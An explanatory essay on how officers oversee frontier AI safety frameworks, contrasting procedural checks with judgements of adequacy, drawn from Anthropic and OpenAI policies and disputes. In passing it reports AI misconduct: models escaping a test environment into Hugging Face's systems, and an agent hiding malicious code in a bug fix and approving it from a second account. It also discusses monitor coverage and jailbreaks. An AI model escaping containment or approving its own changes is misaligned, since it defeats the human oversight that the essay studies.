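# Officers who oversee AI developers' safety frameworks: checking procedure or judging adequacy

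## Frontier safety frameworks and the people who oversee them

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of frontier AI models, the most capable of the day, states which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has one. The frameworks address catastrophic harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or sabotaging the company running it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such frameworks, and each company has assigned certain people to make sure it follows its own.

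It is hard to tell from an officer's title what the job involves. The officer might spend the year confirming that tests took place when the policy required them, or might have the standing to tell the chief executive that the tests were too weak to rely on. Knowing what a framework contains, and where someone has to use judgement in applying it, helps explain why these are different jobs.

### What a framework contains

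A framework starts from a list of threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists four: known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, new kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI systems that an organisation has come to rely on, and AI that automates research fast enough to threaten international security. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI puts a threat on this list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Cybersecurity, one of OpenAI's three categories, has no row of its own in Anthropic's table. An overseer who checks only whether the company followed its policy has no reason to ask about a threat that the policy leaves out.

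For each threat, the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability that calls for stronger protection. Some thresholds leave a great deal open to interpretation. A model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The reader has to decide how much help is significant.

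The threshold for automated AI research is more exact. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It will also treat it as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier pace, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the change and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. At double the pace, one year brings two years' worth of progress. If the effective computing power behind a model normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

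OpenAI uses two capability levels for every threat. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during its development too.

Evaluations are tests of how close a model is to a threshold. They range from question sets that a computer can mark to trials in which people do real laboratory work. A good evaluation needs elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give, for instance by letting it reason step by step or by keeping the best of many attempts. Without elicitation, a poor score could mean that either the model or the test is weak. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked these basic techniques, though it thought the risk of a substantial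 underestimate was low.

Safeguards are the measures that lower the risk. In 2024, Anthropic planned four layers of safeguards against misuse: controls on who gets which kind of access, filters that check requests and answers in real time, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly when someone finds a jailbreak (a way of prompting the model to bypass its restrictions). Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief could use them to run the model without any filter. Others monitor what models do inside the company.

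Developers test safeguards as well as models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system the company built to attack its own biological weapons filters. Between 20 April and 11 September 2026, Anthropic compared the system with outside participants in its bug bounties, who earn rewards for finding jailbreaks. It wanted the system to match or exceed everything those participants could find together, and it declared the goal complete ahead of its January 2027 deadline. This is a harder test than checking that the filters are running, but Anthropic set the target and announced that it had met it.

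Last comes a decision procedure, which settles who reads the evidence and who may approve a release.

### One model, from first test to release

Suppose OpenAI trains a model that may be unusually good at biology. Staff run automated evaluations on it, and experts then do slower examinations, which OpenAI calls "deep dives", to check whether the automated tests measure the right things. They record the results in a Capabilities Report, including whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has reached the High threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on the protections they have built and how they verified that these work.

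Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group assesses the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and can recommend deployment, more evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership then decides. If OpenAI releases the model, it publishes its findings, usually in an accompanying system card that describes the model's abilities, the tests and the safeguards. The company has committed to reassess the safeguards if new evidence emerges.

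Most of these steps leave evidence that an auditor could find, such as a dated test result, a report or a recorded decision. But the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and an auditor cannot determine from the file what is sufficient.

Anthropic follows a similar route but produces two kinds of document on different schedules. It issues a system card with each new release and a Risk Report every three to six months. The Risk Report covers all of the company's public models, along with internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. In it, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

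Parts of a Risk Report take the form of a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, the chapter on misalignment (models acting on goals their developer did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's analysis of the possible threats is sufficient. This form lets a critic challenge one claim and see which other parts of the argument depend on it. An officer could confirm in an afternoon that each of the eight claims has its own section, but deciding whether the claims hold is a research problem.

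Whether a model has crossed a threshold can itself be a matter of opinion. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic put the model below the threshold for automated AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the same threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

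Outsiders with good access have found the line almost as hard to place. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Such a disagreement can arise even when no test has been missed.

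Executives can also hold models back when no threshold requires it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November 2026 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. He also delayed the early training of the next model from November to January, which he described as a proactive step and not a response to a particular danger.

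### From fixed levels to arguments

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's announcement of version 3.0 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had hoped for this, and also that voluntary policies would inform legislation, which has partly happened. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act have started to make frameworks a legal matter for the largest developers.

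Safety frameworks were originally based on if-then commitments, under which a developer introduces a given set of safeguards if a model exceeds a given level of ability. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining the early ones in detail and leaving the later ones largely blank. It activated the third level in May 2025. That same month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels.

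The levels in that scheme were hard to measure, and Anthropic found them "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. In biology, its models came to pass most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. Anthropic says it put the safeguards in place as a precaution in such cases.

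Anthropic also argued that if it paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Version 3.0, from February 2026, therefore separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

The change in the standard of proof may matter more to anyone overseeing the policy than the retreat from unilateral promises. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Instead of setting fixed levels, it asks developers to make a strong argument for safety, and it concedes that parties may disagree about what counts as a good argument. The old scheme also required judgement, for example about what counted as "acceptable levels",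 but it gave an overseer more items to check. The current one depends more on the judgement of whoever decides whether an argument is strong.

### Where the overseers sit

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the framework and is responsible for implementing it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* names Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, as the current officer. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a Head of Preparedness, who leads the work under its framework. Other large developers rely on review councils or senior executives.

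Older industries have a standard way of dividing such work, called the three lines model, which is maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors and common in banking. The first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they manage the risks it creates. The second line gives them expertise and also monitors and challenges their risk management. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board, independently of management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could adopt the model. Research leads and product managers would form the first line; risk, legal and compliance staff would form the second; and an audit team, which medium-sized AI laboratories usually lacked, would form the third.

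A framework officer resembles a member of the second line, since the officer monitors how others handle risk. Someone who isn't racing to finish a model should also find it easier to ask awkward questions about it. But Anthropic's officer also approves releases. Schuett counts legal and compliance staff as second line only if they support the first line without any power to decide; if they are actually responsible for ensuring compliance, they can belong to the first. By that test, Anthropic's officer belongs partly to both. The person best placed to challenge a release is also one of the people who approved it, so an independent challenge has to come from auditors, the board or outside reviewers. OpenAI's advisory group fits the second line better because it recommends and others decide, but it can't stop a release by itself.

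It is uncertain how far this model can be relied on. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, three quarters reported that their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, and he warns that findings from other industries might not carry over to AI companies. Critics of its record in finance say that second-line staff are too close to the people pursuing profit, often lack the skill to challenge them, and may not notice that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. The last criticism seems especially relevant to AI, where the people who trained a new AI model will usually know far more about it than anyone checking their work.

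Suppose an officer opens the file on a new model shortly before release. It contains every biology test that the framework requires, dated before the deadline and signed by the right people. The misuse filters are running. But the testers put each question to the model only once and never let it reason at length, and the filters have been tested only against attacks that the company's own staff thought of. Is the officer's work finished because the file is complete, or must the officer also decide whether the tests and filters were good enough?

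## Checking that the required steps were taken

The officer with the complete file has finished one job, procedural verification, which means checking whether the company took the steps its framework requires, on time and as written. The officer compares each written rule with records of the work, such as dates, logs, test settings and signatures, and concludes that the company met the rule, that it did not, or that it is impossible to tell.

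Officers need a verdict other than pass or fail more often than one might expect. A log may be missing, the rule may have two readings, or no method may exist for measuring what the rule requires. Better record-keeping would fix the missing log, but an ambiguous rule needs redrafting and a missing method needs new research. An officer without that other verdict will be tempted to record all of these cases as passes.

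A framework can reduce the problem by stating in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it couldn't, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen the safeguards. Deciding whether Anthropic had shown this took judgement, but once the company concluded that it hadn't, an officer could simply check whether it had strengthened the safeguards.

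### One check, in order

Version 2.2 also had a rule on elicitation, in which Anthropic promised to test models without the safety training that might hide a dangerous ability. At minimum, it would fine-tune them (train them a little further) to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as rarely as possible. Suppose an officer wants to check whether Anthropic did this for one model.

The officer first finds the clause in the version in force on the day of the test, along with any footnotes and definitions that narrow it. Some clauses impose no firm duty. Version 2.2 said that testing and the decision after it should "ideally" finish within about a month, and that Anthropic expected good security to need roughly 5–10% of its employees. An officer could measure both, but taking six weeks or assigning 4% of employees to security would not clearly break a rule.

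Next, before looking at any results, the officer decides what would count as meeting the clause, because "minimizing refusal rates" doesn't specify a number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows why the officer needs one. On one biology test, the model refused or gave a deliberately limited answer to 8.3% of the questions. OpenAI counts such answers as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals can't make the model look weaker than it is. An officer can check that OpenAI did this by recounting the score. Setting the standard first also keeps the officer from choosing one that the results happen to meet.

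Then the officer obtains the records, starting with the Capability Report, which sets out the test results and the case for the company's conclusion. Because the company's own staff compile that report, the officer also needs the training logs, the settings files and the timestamps from the machines that ran the tests.

Nobody can read every transcript, so the officer samples them. Anthropic planned sampling-based audits for its security controls, and the same method works for tests. If one run in twenty used the wrong settings, ten randomly chosen transcripts would include at least one of those runs only about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), while 59 transcripts would include one about 95% of the time. These figures hold only if the officer picks the transcripts at random. If the testing team picks them, the sample could miss every bad run.

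Raw records can also contain details that are lost in a summary. OpenAI disclosed two such details in its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It ran only 34 of the 40 challenges in CVE-Bench, a public test of finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, because of technical problems with the set-up. In two campaigns totalling 3,526 hours, testers attacked one of the main misuse filters while it was attached to earlier models, not to GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI thought the newer model would probably not change the results much. An officer would need expertise to judge that, but could tell from the version numbers alone that the filter had been tested with different models.

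For every deviation, the officer then records the clause, what happened instead, who approved it and how long it lasted. Small deviations belong in the record too, since several in the same place may point to a rule that staff can't follow or don't take seriously.

The last step is escalation. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous way to report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a route to the board for reports about that officer's own conduct. In 2026, it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Version 2.2 also required the officer to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk, while a breach that added minimal risk could wait for a quarterly summary. To tell the two apart, the officer has to estimate how much danger each breach created, so a check of dates and signatures can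 also require a judgement about safety.

### Anthropic's four shortfalls

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it reviewed its first year under that policy and reported four cases where it had not met the letter of the rules. Anthropic concluded that all four posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. They are useful examples because an officer would need quite different skills to find each one.

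The simplest case was a late evaluation. The policy required evaluations every three months, and Anthropic finished the latest round three days late. It explained that the teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, which made the tests better. That may be a good reason, but an officer checking procedure would still record a missed deadline. Anthropic also admitted that its definition of the interval had been ambiguous, so even this check depended on knowing when the interval began. In the new policy, Anthropic clarified the definition and extended the interval to six months, saying the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing.

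Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks that its old policy named for testing how much a model could do on its own. The new tasks take an expert two to eight hours, and Anthropic considered them a stronger test of the stated benchmark. An officer could prove the substitution by comparing the two lists of tasks. It is harder to say whether the substitution broke a rule, because Anthropic acknowledged that one reading of the policy required it to amend the text as well.

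The new tasks may well have been better, but a rule that names tests in advance also prevents a developer from dropping a test that its model seems likely to fail. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this. A formal amendment would have left a dated explanation for the change, which would help an officer judge whether the new tasks were an improvement or just convenient for the developer.

An officer would need technical knowledge to notice the missing elicitation techniques. Settings files would show whether testers let the model reason step by step or took the best of several attempts, but the officer would have to know that a competent tester would do these things. The officer would then have to work out how much the omission mattered. Suppose a model solves a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. If attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time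 (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A test that allows one try would measure a 10% success rate, but an attacker who can recognise a correct answer and keeps trying would do far better. Anyone could confirm that Anthropic's internal Capability Report disclosed the gaps by reading it. Confirming the company's view that the tests hadn't greatly underestimated the model would take an expert and probably a new round of testing.

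The fourth shortfall concerned a safety margin that nobody knew how to measure. The old policy mentioned a sixfold scaling buffer between the current model and one that would be dangerous. Anthropic measured scale in effective compute, which treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. To verify the buffer, an officer would divide the effective compute at which the dangerous ability appears by the current model's effective compute, and check that the result is at least six. The developer can estimate the current model's effective compute, but it has to predict the other figure because that model doesn't exist yet.

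Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It relied on observation and rough forecasts instead. The buffer was substantial. Anthropic later estimated that effective compute for the leading models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, and at that pace a sixfold buffer is about six months of progress. An officer could record that the tests were not designed to establish the buffer, but could not honestly have certified that it was there.

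Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these shortfalls, including a three-day delay that few outsiders could have discovered. But it was reviewing itself, so the list doesn't show how many shortfalls an outside reviewer would have found, or whether that reviewer would have called them all minimal.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way of tracking compliance. But flexibility makes compliance harder to track, because it leaves less for a tracking system to detect. The old policy, for example, specified using 1% of compute for elicitation, which an officer could check from the computing records. Under the new policy, testers were supposed to match the effort expected of real attackers. This is closer to what matters for safety, but an officer would have to study attackers to know whether the testers had met that standard.

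### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Within days, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required. If so, the company may also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

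The rule appears in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists each capability with the risk it creates and the safeguards OpenAI requires. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use of the model inside the company, and attaches no other condition. The risk column, however, describes how such a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

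OpenAI argued that the safeguards were necessary only for a model with both abilities. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing and governance process. Proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

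Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

The critics have the better case on the wording alone. OpenAI's condition appears in the framework's explanation of a danger but not in its list of what the company must do. A second table also supports their reading, because it already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would add little to that requirement. OpenAI's reading has some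 logic, because the safeguards are meant to reduce the risk in the neighbouring column, which the framework describes as a product of both abilities.

Whether OpenAI complied depends largely on how the rule is read. Under the critics' reading, an officer would check whether OpenAI used the model widely inside the company and whether it had adequate safeguards in place. OpenAI had begun monitoring its internally deployed models five months earlier, including all internal Codex use in standard set-ups. But the monitoring system reviewed activity only afterwards, and OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Under this reading, OpenAI did not meet the rule if its internal use was large-scale.

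Under OpenAI's reading, the officer would instead have to determine whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for this and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench. Other results in the same system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, against 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. Yet the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, the security company Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. An officer with only this evidence should probably record that nobody could tell whether the model had long-range autonomy.

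OpenAI handled its two uncertainties in opposite ways. It couldn't prove that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but it applied the misuse safeguards as a precaution. It also lacked a robust test for long-range autonomy, but it relied on proxies and expert opinion to conclude that the misalignment safeguards were unnecessary. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed those safeguards under either reading of the table, and the dispute over the table would hardly have mattered.

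Anthropic faced a similar difficulty that month with Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case about the risks of misalignment. But it had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, regardless of the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. An officer could therefore confirm that the report existed without first deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold.

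Neither of Nolan's articles reports an official ruling on the Midas complaint. In February, California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute returned in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that an OpenAI model clearly had long-range autonomy. The models had reportedly operated on their own for days, so OpenAI would find it much harder to defend them as it did in February.

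The breach also started a new argument about the framework's wording. Several experts thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of the two definitions of that level requires a model to find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston believed a plain reading covered the breach but conceded that OpenAI could dispute whether the flaws were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold.

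OpenAI has also been revising its rules. In May 2026, before the breach, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit emerging laws. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond those laws. An officer may therefore have to work out which document contains a duty before checking whether the company met it. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

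One of the new requirements should be easier to check than the old one. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools, with a system designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. An officer can tell whether a model has access to tools far more easily than whether it has long-range autonomy, and can use timestamps to measure the delay between detection and alert. The officer would still need a way to find concerning activity that the system never detected.

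Ambiguity also gives power to whoever may resolve it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive settle unintentional ambiguities, and committed the company to clarifying the text in the next update. A company needs someone who can do this quickly, but if that person also checks compliance, they can turn a possible breach into a pass by choosing the more lenient reading. A useful protection would be to write down the interpretation, with reasons and a date, before anyone knows which reading the company needs.

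### Changing the rule first

A developer that can't meet a rule can also pass the check by changing the rule. Anthropic published version 2.2 of its safety framework on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its third safety level, ASL-3. The ASL-3 security standard was meant to make the company highly protected against most attackers trying to steal a model's weights. Version 2.2 narrowed the group of insiders that the standard had to stop.

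In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), Anthropic promised controls against "most insider risk" and excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. In version 2.2, it changed a footnote to promise controls against "basic" insider risk and exclude all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders. The main text of both versions listed internal employees among the threats in scope.

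The new definitions depend on access and have little to do with skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to those systems or can request it for a limited time. A sales employee with no such access would still be in scope, but an engineer who could request an hour on one of those systems would not be, even with no foreign state involved and no unusual talent for theft. The amendment therefore removed many of the people best placed to take the weights.

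Anthropic justified this by citing the dangers the standard was supposed to address. For biological and other weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's restrictions on many requests, than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights would not change the risk much. For automated AI research, its main worry was an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which generally doesn't require theft. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision.

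The argument about weapons has a weak point. The small number of possible thieves is reassuring only if each is very unlikely to act, because a single employee who stole the weights and published them could give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The changelog doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is. Anthropic could answer, perhaps correctly, that a jailbreak remains the easier route, but theft could still do harm, especially if the company's filters improve and jailbreaks become harder to find.

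The timing also gives outsiders reason for suspicion, because a company about to be held to a standard has an interest in finding part of it unnecessary. They would have had less reason if Anthropic had made the same change a year earlier, when the standard was not close to being activated. Anthropic's reasons may still be sound, and it is unclear from the changelog whether the company could have met the older wording.

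A procedural check would do little to settle these doubts. Under version 2.1, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any amendment, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also had to update the public text before the change took effect and record the differences. An officer could confirm that all of these steps were taken. A later check of the company's security would use the narrower footnote, so Anthropic could pass both checks while promising less protection than it had a month before.

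Freezing the rules would be a poor solution, since Anthropic would still be committed to a sixfold buffer that it can't measure. Some amendments also make a rule easier to check. In April 2026, after readers pointed out an unclear phrase about compressing two years of AI progress into one, Anthropic specified that the phrase meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. Clarifying a rule early is much better than clarifying it after a model may have crossed the threshold.

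An officer can make a recent amendment visible by checking the company against the old and new versions and reporting both results, along with who proposed the change and when. For ASL-3 security, the officer would report whether Anthropic's controls met version 2.2 and whether they would also have met version 2.1. If they met only version 2.2, someone would still have to decide whether the company could safely leave those engineers out.

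## Judging whether the safeguards are enough

Whether Anthropic could safely leave those engineers out is a question of adequacy. Someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and the remaining risk low enough, to go ahead. An officer making that judgement has to consider what could happen, including attacks that no rule mentions.

The decision contains five questions:

1. Does the framework cover the right threats?
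2. Do the tests measure the dangerous capability?
3. Do the safeguards work?
4. How much risk remains?
5. Is that much risk acceptable?

The first four are mainly empirical, so better evidence should bring informed people closer to agreement. The last is a value judgement, so two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to release it.

### Threats, tests, safeguards and residual risk

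A framework can leave out a threat that soon turns out to matter. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has no chapter on cyberattacks. Yet Anthropic used the report to raise its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes cyber as the biggest driver of change in the report. According to the commentary, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran one cyber challenge 122 times in July on several models, with internet access and without their usual safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets. One agent tried to hide malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account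 to approve its own change.

What a listed threat covers also matters. In February, Anthropic counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings among the ways its models could cause catastrophic harm. The August version excludes honest mistakes, according to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But in the same report, Anthropic described an unmonitored agent that deleted many jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources, apparently by accident.

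Judging whether a test measures the right thing also requires evidence. In Anthropic's CoBench test, models try to find the root causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic doesn't plan to release, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. It is easy to check that Model 2 scored below that mark, but much harder to know whether 85% is the right mark, because that depends on how well diagnosing old problems predicts the ability to do new research. A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. This was METR's (2026) main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

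Researchers can test safeguards by planting bad behaviour and counting how much of it the safeguards catch. Anthropic did this with the system that monitors how its staff use its models. A second stage of the system cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, leaving people around 50 cases a week to read. But in two of the tests it also threw out most of the real cases, as thezvi points out. Coverage is also limited, since Anthropic samples only 0.2% of some internal traffic. If an agent took 100 harmful actions in that traffic and the monitor sampled each one independently, the monitor would have about an 18% chance of examining at least one of them (1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰).

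Estimating the remaining risk means combining all of this with guesses about what people will do. For novel weapons made by well-resourced groups, thezvi reports that Anthropic multiplied three estimates: a 1–10% chance that each group makes an attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that a successful weapon is used. For one group, the lowest figures give 1 in 200,000 and the highest give 1 in 500. For ten such groups, the range is roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the totals thezvi reports. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. All three estimates concern facts about the world, but nobody can run an experiment to narrow them.

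Suppose everyone accepted the highest of those estimates, 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2% a year. Anthropic notes that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. At 0.2%, they would still be in the tens of billions. Whether that is acceptable depends on what people get in return, who bears the risk and whether they had any say. A virologist can help estimate the risk but has no special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

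Smaller decisions involve the same kind of trade-off. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, the filter that detects dangerous biology requests, to block far fewer harmless ones. Staff can measure how many legitimate questions a filter blocks and how many dangerous ones it misses, but they can't determine by measurement how many scientists it is right to turn away to stop one dangerous request.

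Values also affect the empirical questions. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 300 people could fall below that threshold, and no experiment can show that thousands is the right number. How sure a tester should be before ruling out a dangerous ability also depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. But once someone has made these choices, evidence has to settle whether a model could cause that harm.

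### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

To apply OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard, staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to severe harm and choose safeguards against each. They also choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it has to reach. These levels make parts of the standard concrete, but even when every safeguard passes, the Safety Advisory Group still has to decide whether together they provide enough protection.

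Whether safeguards are enough can also depend on what competitors do. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own requirements. It must first judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Safeguards that were insufficient could therefore become sufficient without any change to them or to the model.

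Anthropic asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, then weighs the risk against the benefits. In its February report, Anthropic said it would assess both marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what its models add to the risk from other developers' systems, and absolute risk is the total if every developer had similar models and practices. Reporting both is a good idea because marginal risk can look small even when the industry as a whole is dangerous. If five companies offered the same help with a weapon, removing any one of them would change little, so each could truthfully report a low marginal risk.

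Anthropic concluded in February that its development and deployment passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because they kept the company in a position to do useful things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. OpenAI's list of what its advisory group should consider doesn't mention benefits. Anthropic is more candid here, since companies presumably release models because they expect some benefit. But Anthropic could cite the value of staying at the frontier to argue for almost any release. A stricter test would compare releasing a particular model with delaying it or giving it to fewer people. Anthropic made this kind of choice when it kept Claude Mythos 5 invitation-only and offered the general public the same model, with broader filters, as Fable 5.

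Both standards give outsiders little to measure. Anthropic uses labels such as "low" and "very low", for which thezvi found no strict definition. In August, Anthropic thought its arguments about misalignment probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Readers can't tell from the labels how much the estimated risk rose, if at all.

### A hundred failed attacks

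A rule can be a poor measure of the risk it is supposed to control. Suppose a framework allows a company to release a model only if red-team testers, who play the part of attackers, try 100 times to get past the model's biological weapons filter and fail every time. All 100 attempts fail, so the company has met the rule, and an officer can confirm this from the logs.

If each attempt has a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of 100 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3%. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is therefore about 3%, so the test is fairly good evidence against a higher rate but can't rule out a lower one. If the true rate were 1%, the testers would still see 100 straight failures 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), yet someone who made 200 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

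Lengthening the test lowers the upper bound only slowly. Bringing it down to 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight failures, and at that rate an attacker with 200 attempts would still have about an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is good enough depends on how much an attacker can do with one success. The company has many chances to notice the attacker and close the account if making the weapon takes weeks of help, but it may have none if a single answer is enough.

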